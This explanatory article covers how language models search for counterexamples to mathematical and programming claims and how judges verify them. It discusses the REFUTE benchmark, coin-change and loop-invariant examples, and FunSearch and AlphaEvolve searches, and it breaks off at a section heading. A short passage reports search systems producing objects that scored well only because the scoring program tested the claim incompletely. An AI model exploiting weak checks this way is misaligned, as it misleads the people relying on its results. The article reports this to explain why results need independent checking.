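# How language models construct counterexamples to mathematical and algorithmic claims, and how people check them

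## What counts as a counterexample, and what has to be checked

A counterexample is a single object that shows a general claim to be false. The number 2 refutes the claim that every prime number is odd, without any argument about primes in general. Mathematicians often look for counterexamples before they spend months on a proof. Programmers look for them too, and call them failing test cases. An input on which a program gives the wrong answer refutes the claim that the program is correct.

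Researchers now use language models, AI systems that produce text and program code, for the same work. A model can report a flaw in a program or theorem by giving a concrete counterexample or by writing a prose refutation, an argument that the claim is false with no concrete object to test. In both cases, a judge has to decide whether the reported flaw is real. A counterexample seems easier to judge because the judge can test it. How much easier depends on what the test involves, which follows from the definition of a counterexample.

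### Two conditions, two checks

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give a definition that fits programs and mathematics alike, and they build REFUTE on it, a benchmark of wrong competition programs for models to break. A claim has a set of conditions H and a proposition P, and it has the form

for all x, H(x) implies P(x).

A counterexample is an object x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false.

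The judge therefore has to check that H holds and that P fails. For the claim that every prime is odd, H is "x is prime" and P is "x is odd". The number 2 is a counterexample because it is prime and not odd. The number 4 is not odd either, but it is not prime, so it has no bearing on the claim.

This mistake is easy to avoid with numbers this small, but people and models often make it with larger objects, partly because they notice the failure of P first, and partly because objects that fail P tend to be plentiful among those that don't satisfy H. In the study by Sinha and colleagues, H requires the input to respect the format and size limits in the problem statement, which a validator program checks. P is the proposition that the program under test solves the problem, which is checked by comparing its output with that of a trusted reference solution. The researchers asked two models of the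 time, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, to find a failing input for each of 324 incorrect programs, and 45 of R1's answers and 36 of V3's failed validation. These failures disappeared once the models could run code and resubmit after a rejection.

A counterexample can pass the first check and still be wrong. In another experiment, the same researchers had models write a random input generator and a slow, simple program to serve as the standard of correctness for P. On average, 35% of the samples ended in a wrong counterexample. Invalid inputs caused 14% of these, and errors in the slow program caused the other 86%. The models date from early 2025 and the rates are out of date, but a judge today can still encounter either error.

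### Making change

A cashier can pay out an amount by repeatedly taking the largest coin that doesn't exceed what is still owed. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm. The claim is that it always uses the fewest coins. Here x is a set of coin values and an amount. H is the condition that the coin values are whole numbers that include 1, the supply of each coin is unlimited, and the amount is a positive whole number. P is the proposition that no other way to pay the amount uses fewer coins than the greedy algorithm.

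If the coins are 1, 3 and 4 and the amount is 6, the cashier takes a 4 and then two 1s, using three coins. H holds because the set includes a 1 and the amount is a positive whole number. P fails because two 3s also make 6, using only two coins.

The judge only had to find a payment with fewer than three coins, not the smallest possible number of coins. The payment 3 + 3 is a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm a fact quickly. It saves almost no work with three small denominations but can save a great deal with many large ones, because finding the true minimum is NP-hard in general (Niewiarowska and Adamaszek, 2008, *Combinatorics of the change-making problem*), so no known method is fast on every large instance. If a model reports the better payment along with the coins and the amount, the judge only has to add up that payment rather than search for one.

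If the 1 is removed, leaving only coins 3 and 4, a cashier paying the same amount, 6, takes a 4 and cannot pay the remaining 2. This failure is far more striking than one wasted coin, but it refutes nothing, because the set has no 1 and so H is false. Niewiarowska and Adamaszek assume throughout that the smallest coin is 1, because without it some amounts cannot be paid.

A prose refutation of the same claim might run as follows. The greedy method takes the largest coin without checking what remainder that leaves, and it never undoes a choice. The remainder can be one that only small coins can pay. Therefore the method does not always use the fewest coins.

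The conclusion is true and the reasoning sounds right, but the argument does not refute anything. Every sentence of it also fits the American coins 1, 5, 10 and 25, for which the greedy method is optimal at every amount, as Cai (2008) notes in *Canonical Coin Systems for Change-Making Problems*. The argument depends on the claim that the greedy method "can leave" a bad remainder. To confirm that claim, the judge has to find the counterexample, a case where a bad remainder does arise and a better payment exists.

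A written argument can use a general theorem to refute the claim that the greedy method works for a particular coin system. Cai proves a theorem by Kozen and Zaks about systems with three coin values, 1, c₂ and c₃. If dividing c₃ by c₂ gives quotient q and remainder r, the greedy method fails for some amount exactly when 0 < r < c₂ − q. For coins 1, 3 and 4, q and r are both 1, and 0 < 1 < 2, so the method fails for some amount. This refutation is sound, and it is more useful than the example alone because the same test decides every three-coin system. However, the person judging it must either read the proof or trust it, and trust can be misplaced. Niewiarowska and Adamaszek mention that an earlier published theorem, meant to characterise the coin systems on which the greedy method works, contained a major error.

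A judge who reads Cai's proof will find a counterexample in it. The proof uses the amount c₂ + c₃ − 1 to show that the condition forces a failure. The greedy method pays this amount with one c₃ and c₂ − 1 ones, for a total of c₂ coins. The same amount can be paid with q + 1 coins of value c₂ and r − 1 ones, for a total of q + r coins, which is less than c₂ by assumption. For c₂ = 3 and c₃ = 4, the amount is 6 and the better payment is 3 + 3.

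Theory also helps when a search finds no counterexample. Kozen and Zaks proved that the smallest failing amount, if there is one, lies strictly between c₃ + 1 and the sum of the two largest coins. For coins 1, 3 and 4, these bounds are 5 and 7, so only 6 needs testing. If 6 had passed, the greedy method would have been optimal for these coins at every amount. Without such a bound, testing a thousand amounts and finding no failure would not prove the claim.

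### A loop and a state it never reaches

Claims about programs often concern what happens along the way and not the final output. An invariant is a property that someone claims to hold every time a program reaches a given point. Take this loop, and let the point be the top of the loop, just before the test:

```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + i
    i = i + 1
```

Suppose the claim is that s is at most 2i. Here x is a state of the program, given by the values of i, s and n. H is the condition that the program can reach x at the top of the loop, and P is the inequality s ≤ 2i.

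| i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 2i | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The claim holds up to i = 5, where s is exactly 10, but fails at i = 6, where s is 15, which is more than 12. Testing the program with every n up to 5 won't reveal the violation, which first appears at n = 6. A judge can confirm it by running the loop or by adding 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5.

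Now take the claim that s is at least 0. It is true because the loop only adds 0, 1, 2 and so on. The usual way to prove such a claim is by induction. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying hardware designs with the help of a language model, sets out the two requirements: the property must hold in the initial state, and every step from a state with the property must lead to a state that also has it. An invariant that meets both requirements is inductive.

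The property "s is at least 0" does not meet the second requirement. It holds in the state i = −5, s = 0, n = 6, but one pass through the loop adds −5 to s, which makes s = −5. Verification researchers call such a state a counterexample to induction. The name can be misleading, because this state does not refute the claim itself. The program starts with i = 0 and only ever increases i, so i is never −5 and the state fails H.

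Su and colleagues show that if a property is a true invariant, the program can never reach a state from which one step breaks the property. If the program could reach such a state, it could take that step, and the property would not be an invariant.

The state does refute a different claim, that one pass of the loop leads from any state with s ≥ 0 to another state with s ≥ 0. For that claim, H is only the condition that s ≥ 0 and i < n, which the state satisfies. So a proof by induction needs a stronger property, and adding "i ≥ 0" is enough. Both parts hold at the start, and if s and i are both at least 0, then so are s + i and i + 1.

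One could instead exclude only the state i = −5, s = 0, which is legitimate because the program never reaches it, but induction would then fail at i = −4, s = 0, and after that at i = −3. A short condition that excludes all these states is more useful, and Su and colleagues use a language model to find such conditions. In their small example, a circuit computes a + b + c in two branches, each with two stages. One branch stores a + b and c, the other stores a + c and b, and in the next cycle each branch adds its two stored values. The claim that the two results always agree is true, but induction fails on a state the circuit never reaches, in which the present results agree but the stored pairs have different sums. The missing condition is that the stored pairs have equal sums.

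A judge who receives only the values cannot easily tell these cases apart. Both "i = 6, s = 15" and "i = −5, s = 0" come with a broken property, but some run of the program ends in the first state and no run ends in the second. *SV-LIB 1.0* (Beyer, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for exchanging verification tasks between tools that makes this difference explicit. In this format, a counterexample to the program itself records a path from the start. A counterexample to a proposed proof may contain a "leap", an explicit jump to a state that satisfies the stated invariant, whether or not any run reaches that state.

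Their example is a loop that computes x + y by moving units from y to x until y is no longer positive. The stated invariant is that the sum of x and y never changes. For a run that starts with x = 1 and y = 1, the witness is the state x = 3, y = −1. The sum is still 2, so the invariant holds, but the loop stops because y is not positive and returns 3 instead of 2. The program is correct because y never becomes negative from a valid start, but the proof lacks the condition that y is at least 0.

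Sometimes the judge has a state that breaks induction, but neither a run that reaches it nor a proof that no run does. The claim is then undecided. Searching all runs up to some length helps, and Su and colleagues use such a search to discard false invariants early, but they acknowledge that it can miss some. For example, any search that stopped after five passes would fail to rule out "s is at most 2i".

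### What a check costs

The easiest counterexample to check is a finite input that a machine can run. Examples are the coin values with the amount 6, and n = 6 for the loop. For such violations, Beyer and colleagues require the witness to fix every choice that the program leaves open, so that an interpreter can replay the path to the failure. The person checking does not need to understand why the program fails, but does need to trust the validator and the reference solution. Minimisation, which reduces a failing input to a smaller one that still fails, matters to human checking because a person may be unable to take in an input of a hundred thousand numbers.

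Other counterexamples are explicit objects that can't be checked by running them, but can be checked with a short calculation. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example, the absolute value function |x|, which refutes the claim that every continuous function is differentiable. Evaluating |x| at a million points would not prove that it is continuous or that it fails to be differentiable. It is continuous because ||x| − |y|| is never more than |x − y|, so nearby inputs have nearby values. It is not differentiable at 0 because the slope |h|/h is 1 for every positive h and −1 for every negative h, so it has no single limit as h shrinks. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 also has no derivative there, but it is not a counterexample because it is not continuous. The two checks are the same as before, but each is now a short proof that the judge must be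 able to follow. A computer can also check the proof. Li and colleagues ask their models for a formal proof that the object meets the hypothesis and violates the conclusion, and they check it in Lean, software for writing formal statements and proofs.

The most demanding cases require an infinite family of examples and a proof that covers the whole family. For instance, a weaker claim about the cashier's greedy method is that it may not be optimal, but there is some fixed number C such that it never uses more than C times as many coins as necessary. Coins 1, 3 and 4 do not refute this claim, because the greedy method uses three coins to make 6 where two would be enough, a ratio of only 1.5. No single coin system and amount can refute it, because C can always be set larger than the ratio they give.

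Refuting the weakened claim takes a family of examples that together rule out every constant C. For each whole number k from 3 upwards, the coins are 1, k and k + 1, and the amount is 2k. The greedy method takes one coin of k + 1 and pays the remaining k − 1 in 1s, so it uses k coins, while two coins of value k would do. The ratio is k/2, which exceeds any C once k is large enough. Setting k to 3 gives the original example. A judge can run the case k = 3 or k = 100 to catch slips, but only the argument for every k refutes the weakened claim, so a good part of what the judge reads is a proof.

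Claims that a program eventually stops raise the same difficulty, because the counterexample is a run that never ends. Beyer and colleagues modify their adding loop so that it lowers y only while y is above 1. If y starts at 1, the loop runs forever, which nobody can confirm by waiting. Their witness therefore gives a finite start and a condition that is supposed to hold on every later pass, and a checker must reason about whether the condition keeps the program inside the loop. The condition printed in their example is y = 0, which appears to be a slip, because the loop would exit at y = 0. The condition that does persist is y = 1. The starting values in the witness are correct, so the apparent error is in the condition, the one part that a reader has to check by reasoning.

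### False claims and faulty proofs

The state i = −5, s = 0 does not refute the claim that s is always at least 0, which is true, but it does expose an error in a careless proof of it. Suppose somebody writes, "s is 0 at the start; each pass adds i to s, and adding i to a number that is at least 0 leaves it at least 0; so s is always at least 0." The middle step is false as stated, because adding −5 to 0 gives −5.

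In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos (1963) built a long classroom dialogue around this distinction. His pupils discuss Euler's conjecture that the corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2, together with a proof of it. Lakatos calls a counterexample "local" if it refutes a step of the proof and "global" if it refutes the conjecture. Gregory Currie, writing about Lakatos, explains that a counterexample that is local but not global calls for a new premise to replace the refuted one, and that the conjecture may survive. The state i = −5, s = 0 is a counterexample of this kind, and "i is at least 0" is the repair.

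A counterexample can also be global and not local. Here is a bad proof that the greedy cashier is optimal: "At each step the largest coin that fits reduces the remaining amount by as much as any single coin can; so the method finishes in the fewest steps." For coins 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6, the stated premise is still true but the conclusion is false. Currie explains that in such a case the proof depends on an unstated premise. Here it is that the biggest reduction now never requires extra coins later. A judge with the counterexample knows for certain that the claim is false but still does not know which line of the proof is at fault.

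A true claim has no counterexamples, so a counterexample to the claim can't be what reveals a gap in its proof. A judge who dismisses every objection that lacks a counterexample will therefore reject correct reports of broken proofs. The opposite mistake is to treat a broken proof as a refutation of the claim. Li and colleagues had to guard against this when they made practice problems for their models by deleting a hypothesis from a proved theorem. If the original proof relied on that hypothesis, it no longer works, but the new statement may still be true because another proof might not need the hypothesis. They accept that a counterexample exists only after verifying an object that meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

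Some gaps do not even have a local counterexample. Take another proof about the loop: "at the top of the loop s equals i(i − 1)/2; the product of two consecutive whole numbers is never negative; so s is at least 0." Every line is true, but the first needs an argument and has none. No program state will expose the omission, because the formula always holds. The only way to find the gap is to read the proof and ask why the first line is true. Lakatos remarks that "the checking of an ordinary proof is a very delicate enterprise", and that mistakes in informal proofs have sometimes gone unnoticed for decades, if not centuries.

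## How a model searches for the object

Finding a counterexample usually takes far more work than checking one. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) says that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps, was quick to check but hard to find among the many possible maps.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why nearly all of the most famous results by language models had been examples or counterexamples. OpenAI had announced solutions to ten open problems a few days earlier. To answer his question, Gowers listed eight ways mathematicians look for such objects.

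### Eight ways to find an example

The simplest way to search is to try standard examples one after another. Gowers quotes Ryan O'Donnell's advice to test any claim about Boolean functions, which take several bits and return one, on a few familiar functions, including dictators (which copy one input bit), parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) and majority. For example, dictators and parity both satisfy the claim that if a Boolean function returns 1 on exactly half its inputs, then it has a bit whose flip changes the output for at least half of all inputs. Majority on five bits refutes the claim, because flipping a bit changes the output only when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of their 16 settings.

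A "just-do-it" construction builds the object in steps and meets one requirement at each step. For example, it can refute the claim that an infinite list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. The construction builds a new sequence whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence on the list, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second sequence, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so the list does not contain it.

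Random choices can also produce a counterexample. For example, they can refute the claim that any six people include four who all know each other or four who are all strangers. A coin toss for each of the 15 pairs decides whether they know each other. There are 15 groups of four, and each comes out all acquainted or all strangers with probability 2/64. The expected number of such groups is 15/32, which is less than one, so at least one outcome has no such group and is a counterexample. Repeating the tosses until such an outcome appears gives the counterexample itself.

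A model can show that a generic object is a counterexample by proving that the exceptions are negligible. The claim that every real number is a root of some non-zero polynomial with whole-number coefficients is false, because there are only countably many such polynomials, each with finitely many roots. Almost every real number is therefore a counterexample, but the judge gets only a proof, with no specific number to test.

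Gowers expects language models to do well with these four methods, though he adds that a random construction often needs a new idea to show that the probabilities are as required. He does not say how well he expects models to combine standard examples by products, quotients or limits. For example, the product of two non-zero whole numbers is never zero, but this fails for pairs of whole numbers multiplied entry by entry, since (1, 0) times (0, 1) is (0, 0). Combining examples this way seems to require mainly knowledge and patience, so models probably do well at it too.

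The other three methods require more judgement about whether an approach is making progress. One of them leaves parts of the object undecided until the constraints determine them. Suppose the greedy cashier has coins 1, a and b, where a is less than b and both are undecided. The model can try the amount 2a, which two coins of value a can pay. The cashier goes wrong only by taking b first, so b can be at most 2a. The remainder, 2a − b, is less than a, so the cashier pays it in 1s and uses 1 + 2a − b coins. This is more than two only if b is at most 2a − 2. Since b is at least a + 1, a must be at least 3, and the smallest solution is a = 3 and b = 4, the coins used earlier.

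Trying to prove a claim can show where it fails. For example, a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards would have to rule out every possible divisor, including 41. But n² + n is n(n + 1), so 41 divides the value whenever it divides n or n + 1. The first case after n = 0 is n = 40, where the value is 1681, or 41 × 41.

Successive approximation means starting with a guess that fails, working out why, and repairing it. Consider the claim that if a network contains no triangle, two colours are enough to give linked points different colours. A triangle needs three colours, but the claim excludes triangles. The third colour is needed because two colours have to alternate around a loop, which is impossible when the number of points is odd. The repair is to make the loop longer while keeping the number of points odd. A loop of five points contains no triangle and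 still needs three colours.

### Why some of these methods may suit language models

Gowers is confident that models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to get through many failed attempts. He therefore expects them to do best where the right approach is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. He finds some support in the reactions of experts, who were often amazed at first and then decided that the approach was not very novel. The refutation of the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in the plane, fits this pattern. According to Schneier on Security, it used ideas from algebraic number theory, and an expert in that field who had set out to find a counterexample would probably have succeeded.

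He rejects the simpler explanation that models are particularly suited to existential statements, which assert that some object exists. Almost all mathematical research, including research that ends in a theorem, requires finding something, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work or a property that links a hypothesis to a conclusion.

The logical form of a result is also a poor guide to whether it is an example. Vinogradov's theorem states that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes. A 1981 result by Gluskin states that there is a positive constant c such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional normed spaces at distance at least cn from each other. Both statements have the same form, in which a number exists such that, for every n it covers, certain other objects exist. Yet Gowers calls Vinogradov's result unquestionably a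 theorem and Gluskin's an example, because the hard part of Gluskin's work was constructing the two spaces.

Whether an example counts as a *counter*example depends on what people believed beforehand. One of OpenAI's ten results was a group that is not sofic, which roughly means that finite permutations cannot approximate it. OpenAI presented it as a counterexample to a conjecture, but Gowers prefers to call it the first example of such a group, because he doubts that many experts firmly believed that all groups were sofic. He also stresses that models can prove difficult universal statements, but observes that the strongest theorems they have proved have mostly fallen short of their strongest counterexamples.

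Gowers finds that language models lack a "nose" for progress, the ability to abandon most branches of a search early. In his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, the model often ended by reducing his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five reductions with no visible progress. He suggests that published proofs contain little information about this skill because they leave out the dead ends. These are one mathematician's impressions of celebrated successes, with no count of the failures behind them. He proposes a better test, in which weaker models with limited access to the literature would attempt a carefully designed set of problems.

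### Search guided by a score

For some claims, a program can help judge progress. This requires a score, a number that measures how close a candidate comes to violating the claim.

Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, applied this idea to conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges. One conjecture says that every connected graph with n ≥ 3 points satisfies

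λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1.

Here μ is the largest number of edges no two of which share an endpoint, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which points are joined. Building a graph on 19 points takes 171 yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible edge. Wagner had a small neural network make these decisions one at a time, and a program computed λ + μ once the graph was complete. He kept the best graphs of each batch, adjusted the network to make their decisions more likely, and generated the next batch. After about 5,000 rounds, typically a few hours on an ordinary computer, λ + μ fell to 5.16, below the conjectured minimum of 5.24.

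The graph has two hubs, each joined to eight dead-end points and to one shared middle point. A person can check it without a computer. Every edge touches a hub, so at most two edges can have no endpoint in common, and μ = 2. λ can be found by labelling each dead-end point 1, each hub √10 and the middle point 2. At every point, the neighbours' labels then add up to √10 times the point's own label. In a connected graph, positive labels with this property always give the largest eigenvalue, so λ = √10. Wagner later learned that someone had already refuted the conjecture, but with a graph of 600 points.

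A search can also help without reaching a counterexample. For another conjecture, Wagner needed a graph with a value of zero or less, and the best 30-point graph the search found had a value of about 0.4. But the top graphs all had the same shape, a long path with a star near its middle. He enlarged and varied this shape himself and found a counterexample with 203 points.

*PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) alternates between a simple search, which improves each graph by small changes, and a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which is trained only on the best graphs so far and generates new ones for the search to start from. In one example, the goal is a graph on 20 points with as many edges as possible but no triangle. The known maximum is 100 edges. In 40,000 runs from an empty graph, the simple search reached 99 edges twice and never reached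 100. A small transformer trained on the best quarter of the results then wrote 100,000 new graphs, of which about 37,000 had the right format. Starting from these, the same search reached 100 edges 46 times. With a larger effort on a harder problem, the method refuted a conjecture that had been open for 30 years.

### Letting a language model write the candidates

In the systems above, the network produces the graph itself. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch a year before PatternBoost. FunSearch instead uses a language model to write programs that produce the object. One of its problems is to find as large a cap set as possible. A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. A new record refutes any guess that the old one was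 the maximum.

The candidate is a short function that gives every vector a priority. In dimension eight there are 6,561 vectors. A fixed program builds a set by repeatedly adding the vector with the highest priority, skipping any that would complete a forbidden triple. The score is the size of the set. FunSearch can start from a function that gives all vectors the same priority. If the program breaks ties in dictionary order, this function scores 256, because the set contains exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s.

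FunSearch keeps a database of functions that ran properly and gave valid sets. It draws two of them, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them into a prompt in order of score, as versions 0 and 1. The prompt ends with the header of version 2, and the language model writes the rest. FunSearch runs and scores the result, stores it if it is valid, and repeats. To keep the functions varied, it keeps several separate populations and periodically replaces the worst half of these populations with copies of good functions from the others. After about a million samples, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension eight, larger than any known before.

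Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why searching among programs can help. Many elegant objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre objects where an ordinary search gets stuck often do not. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. They usually had it write search programs. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the model can start a search that runs through millions of candidates quickly.

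Researchers used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, matching the best known results in most cases and improving on several. One experiment corrected their own belief about an inequality between the roots of a polynomial and the roots of its derivative, with two adjustable constants. They thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make it true for all polynomials whose roots sum to zero. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out every other pair, but it found none for a small region of pairs. The researchers then noticed that they had not made full use of the condition on the sum. For instance, an odd number of real roots of equal non-zero size cannot sum to zero. The failed search was only evidence that the inequality holds in that region, since a longer search might have found a counterexample. A proof by Tang later settled the matter.

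The same researchers looked for counterexamples to conjectures by Schmeisser, Borcea, Smale, Crouzeix, Sidorenko and Duchi, among others, and found none. These failures are only weak evidence for the conjectures, because the searches covered limited sizes and forms.

By 2026 this kind of search had become cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles for $28, using a single script that calls a language model once per round and keeps no database of programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve to find tables of 0s and 1s with many 1s and no forbidden pattern. The programs these searches find are not always easy to understand. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve found a much better program overnight,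 which the mathematicians then had to "decompile" into something with human meaning.

### When the score gives no partial credit

If the score is 1 for a counterexample and 0 for everything else, all candidates tie until the search succeeds, so selection can't favor any of them and the loop is no better than unguided sampling. Wagner faced nearly this problem when he looked for two graphs that share a certain set of eigenvalues but where only one has a certain regularity. None of his scores worked well. Some runs found a pair, but he thought this was largely a coincidence.

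Researchers therefore try to design scores that reward near misses. In the triangle problem, Charton and colleagues often got slightly better results when they scored each graph by its number of edges minus twice its number of triangles than when they gave minus infinity to any graph with a triangle. Deleting an edge from a triangle always raises this score, so the best graphs still have no triangles.

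Georgiev and colleagues had a similar choice when they asked whether seven infinite cylinders of equal radius can all touch each other. They measured how far each pair was from touching and added up the squares of these errors, because counting the touching pairs would give no credit for cylinders that almost touch. AlphaEvolve brought the total down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. This is not a proof, but it is close enough that known techniques could turn it into one. With eight cylinders, the total never fell below 0.003.

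When the test for a counterexample is yes-or-no, people may need to invent a score to guide the search. The Erdős–Gyárfás conjecture is that every finite graph whose points each have at least three edges contains a cycle whose length is a power of 2 (4, 8, 16 and so on). Georgiev and colleagues used a score that penalised graphs for each such cycle and for points with fewer than three edges. They searched graphs of up to 40 points and found no counterexample.

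Partial credit can also mislead. Another conjecture says that any 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points, with no three in a line, include k points that form a convex polygon. The researchers scored sets of points by the number of such polygons, so a counterexample would have scored zero. For every k they tried up to 8, AlphaEvolve found a set with exactly one. Mathematicians have proved the conjecture for k up to 6, so the search reached one even where zero is impossible. A score of one for k = 7 or 8 is therefore very weak evidence about whether a counterexample exists.

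A search may also produce an object that scores well only because the scoring program doesn't fully test the claim. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this when, for example, a scoring program checked only selected points to see whether a function was positive. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests. The final object therefore needs a separate check against the claim.

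### Reasoning in text and writing search code

A single model can also look for a counterexample by reasoning in text, with no program to score its attempts. Li and colleagues have one model find an example this way and a second model attempt the Lean proof. Because this approach needs no score, it can handle claims for which nobody knows how to measure how close a failed attempt came. But the model gets no outside feedback while it chooses the example, and it cannot test millions of candidates in prose.

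A model that can run code can write a search suited to the claim and revise the search if it fails. The agent in *OEIS Open* (2026), which works on conjectures about integer sequences, has Python, a computer algebra system and Lean, and it may prove or disprove each conjecture. It stops when it has resolved the conjecture or reached a limit. In runs on the full set, that limit is usually the spending cap of $50 per conjecture. The agent in *The Little Scientist* (2026) must state what effect it expects from each change to the code and compare this with the result before making the next change. Asking for this in the prompt was not enough, so the researchers made the agent fill in a worksheet.

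*Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (2026) describes a search by coding agents for large sets of six-letter words over a four-letter alphabet in which turning any word into another takes at least three edits. Such sets can serve as DNA barcodes that can still be identified after a single error. The best known set had 114 words and came from an evolutionary search in 2011–2012, and a recent search guided by a language model had reached 113. The agents treated all 4,096 words as points of a graph, joined any two that were fewer than three edits apart, and looked for a large set of points with no edges between them. They considered only sets that stay the same under certain swaps of letters, and found one with 120 words.

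Programs that shared no code with the search confirmed that the set is valid. The agents also kept notes on which kinds of symmetry they had exhausted, and errors in these notes hid one of the project's improvements for three weeks. When an agent records that a kind of symmetry is exhausted, it claims that no better set with that symmetry exists, but it produces no object that anyone can test.

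## Finding an input on which a wrong program fails

Programming contests produce thousands of wrong programs, usually alongside a correct one for the same problem, so researchers can use them to measure how well language models find counterexamples. On Codeforces, a large contest website, contestants can "hack" a rival's program that has passed the initial tests by reading it and submitting an input on which they expect it to fail. They gain points for a successful hack and lose points for a failed one.

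Sinha and colleagues built REFUTE from this material in February 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the strongest reasoning models of the time, found a failing input for only about 9% of the wrong programs, although its contest rating implied it could solve about 48% of the problems. The researchers concluded that refuting a wrong solution can be harder for a model than writing a correct one. Models have scored much higher on later tests, but those tests use different wrong programs, and the choice of programs strongly affects the score.

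### How the researchers chose the programs

Sinha and colleagues started with 647 problems from Codeforces contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. They dropped 152 that allow several correct outputs or require the program to interact with a grader, because comparing outputs with a reference solution does not work for these. They dropped another 92 with a difficulty rating below 1200, where a wrong program is more likely to contain a trivial slip. This left 403 problems.

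For each problem they took one wrong program. They considered only programs that gave a wrong answer, leaving out those that were merely too slow or used too much memory, and ranked them by

score = 10,000·h + t + 10·b.

Here h is 1 if somebody hacked the program after it had passed every test written by the problem setters, and 0 otherwise. The variable t is the number of tests the program passed before it failed, and b is 1 if the programmer had a rating of at least 2000. The large constant puts hacked programs ahead of all others. Among programs that nobody hacked, an expert's program that passed 30 tests scores 40 and ranks above a weaker contestant's program that passed 35. The median program in the final set had passed 17 tests.

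The next filter removed programs that fail on random inputs. Given only the problem statement, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model, wrote a program to generate random tests. The researchers ran these tests for up to a minute per problem and discarded the 58 wrong programs that failed any of them. Finally, an expert removed 21 programs whose authors had deliberately planted an error that appears only when the input contains one particular, unlikely number. The researchers suspect these were bait for hackers.

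The remaining 324 programs, nearly all in C++, cover problems rated from 1200 to 3500. Codeforces does not publish the full inputs on which they failed, except for very small ones, so a model cannot simply look up the answer.

### The task and its scoring

The model receives the problem statement and the wrong program and writes a new program that prints a failing input. For a small input, the new program can be a single print command. For an input with a hundred thousand numbers, the model can write a loop that generates them. The new program has one minute to finish.

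Sinha and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack items with the highest total value into a bag with a weight limit. The wrong program always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram among those that still fit. Suppose the limit is 9 kg, one item weighs 7 kg and is worth $8, and three others weigh 3 kg and are worth $3 each. The wrong program takes the 7 kg item, because it is worth more per kilogram than the others, and then has no room for anything else. It outputs 8, but the correct answer is 9, from taking the three lighter items.

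This input counts as a success because it passes the validator and the wrong program's output on it differs from the reference solution's. The model does not have to give the correct output or explain the error. It can therefore get full credit by guessing a failing input, but gets none for diagnosing the error correctly without providing such an input.

### Scores from early 2025

The researchers tested five models in five conditions. For each model, the table gives the percentage of the 324 programs for which it found a failing input, next to the percentage of problems it could solve, as estimated from its rating.

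| Model | Estimated solving rate | No examples | Three examples | Correct solution shown | Can run code | Can run code, with demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 | – | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

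In the three-example condition, the prompt included three other wrong programs, each with an expert's explanation of how it fails. The examples made little difference. One percentage point is about three programs, so most gaps within a row are too small to mean much.

When the models could run code, they could run anything they liked, up to ten times. For example, they could print the wrong program's intermediate values, or write their own version of a subroutine and compare the two. R1's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%, about nine more programs, while o3-mini's fell slightly.

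When R1 could run code, it also stopped producing the invalid inputs that had made 45 of its answers fail. Since R1 found failing inputs for at most 28 programs in any condition, at least 250 of its 324 answers must have failed for some other reason. Most of these were probably valid inputs on which the wrong program gave the right answer. R1 therefore seems to have had much more trouble finding the flaw than following the input rules.

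People who look for inputs that break a program often generate many random ones with a structure they suspect will cause trouble, such as long thin trees or numbers with many common divisors. The models rarely tried this on their own. When the researchers told them to, most models scored worse overall, but together they broke 6% of the programs that had resisted every earlier attempt. Results from using one fixed strategy for all programs therefore probably understate what a model could do if it chose well between reasoning and random search.

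Newer models appear to have no published REFUTE scores. The 9% result is from early 2025 and should not be used to judge what models can do now.

### Is refuting harder than solving?

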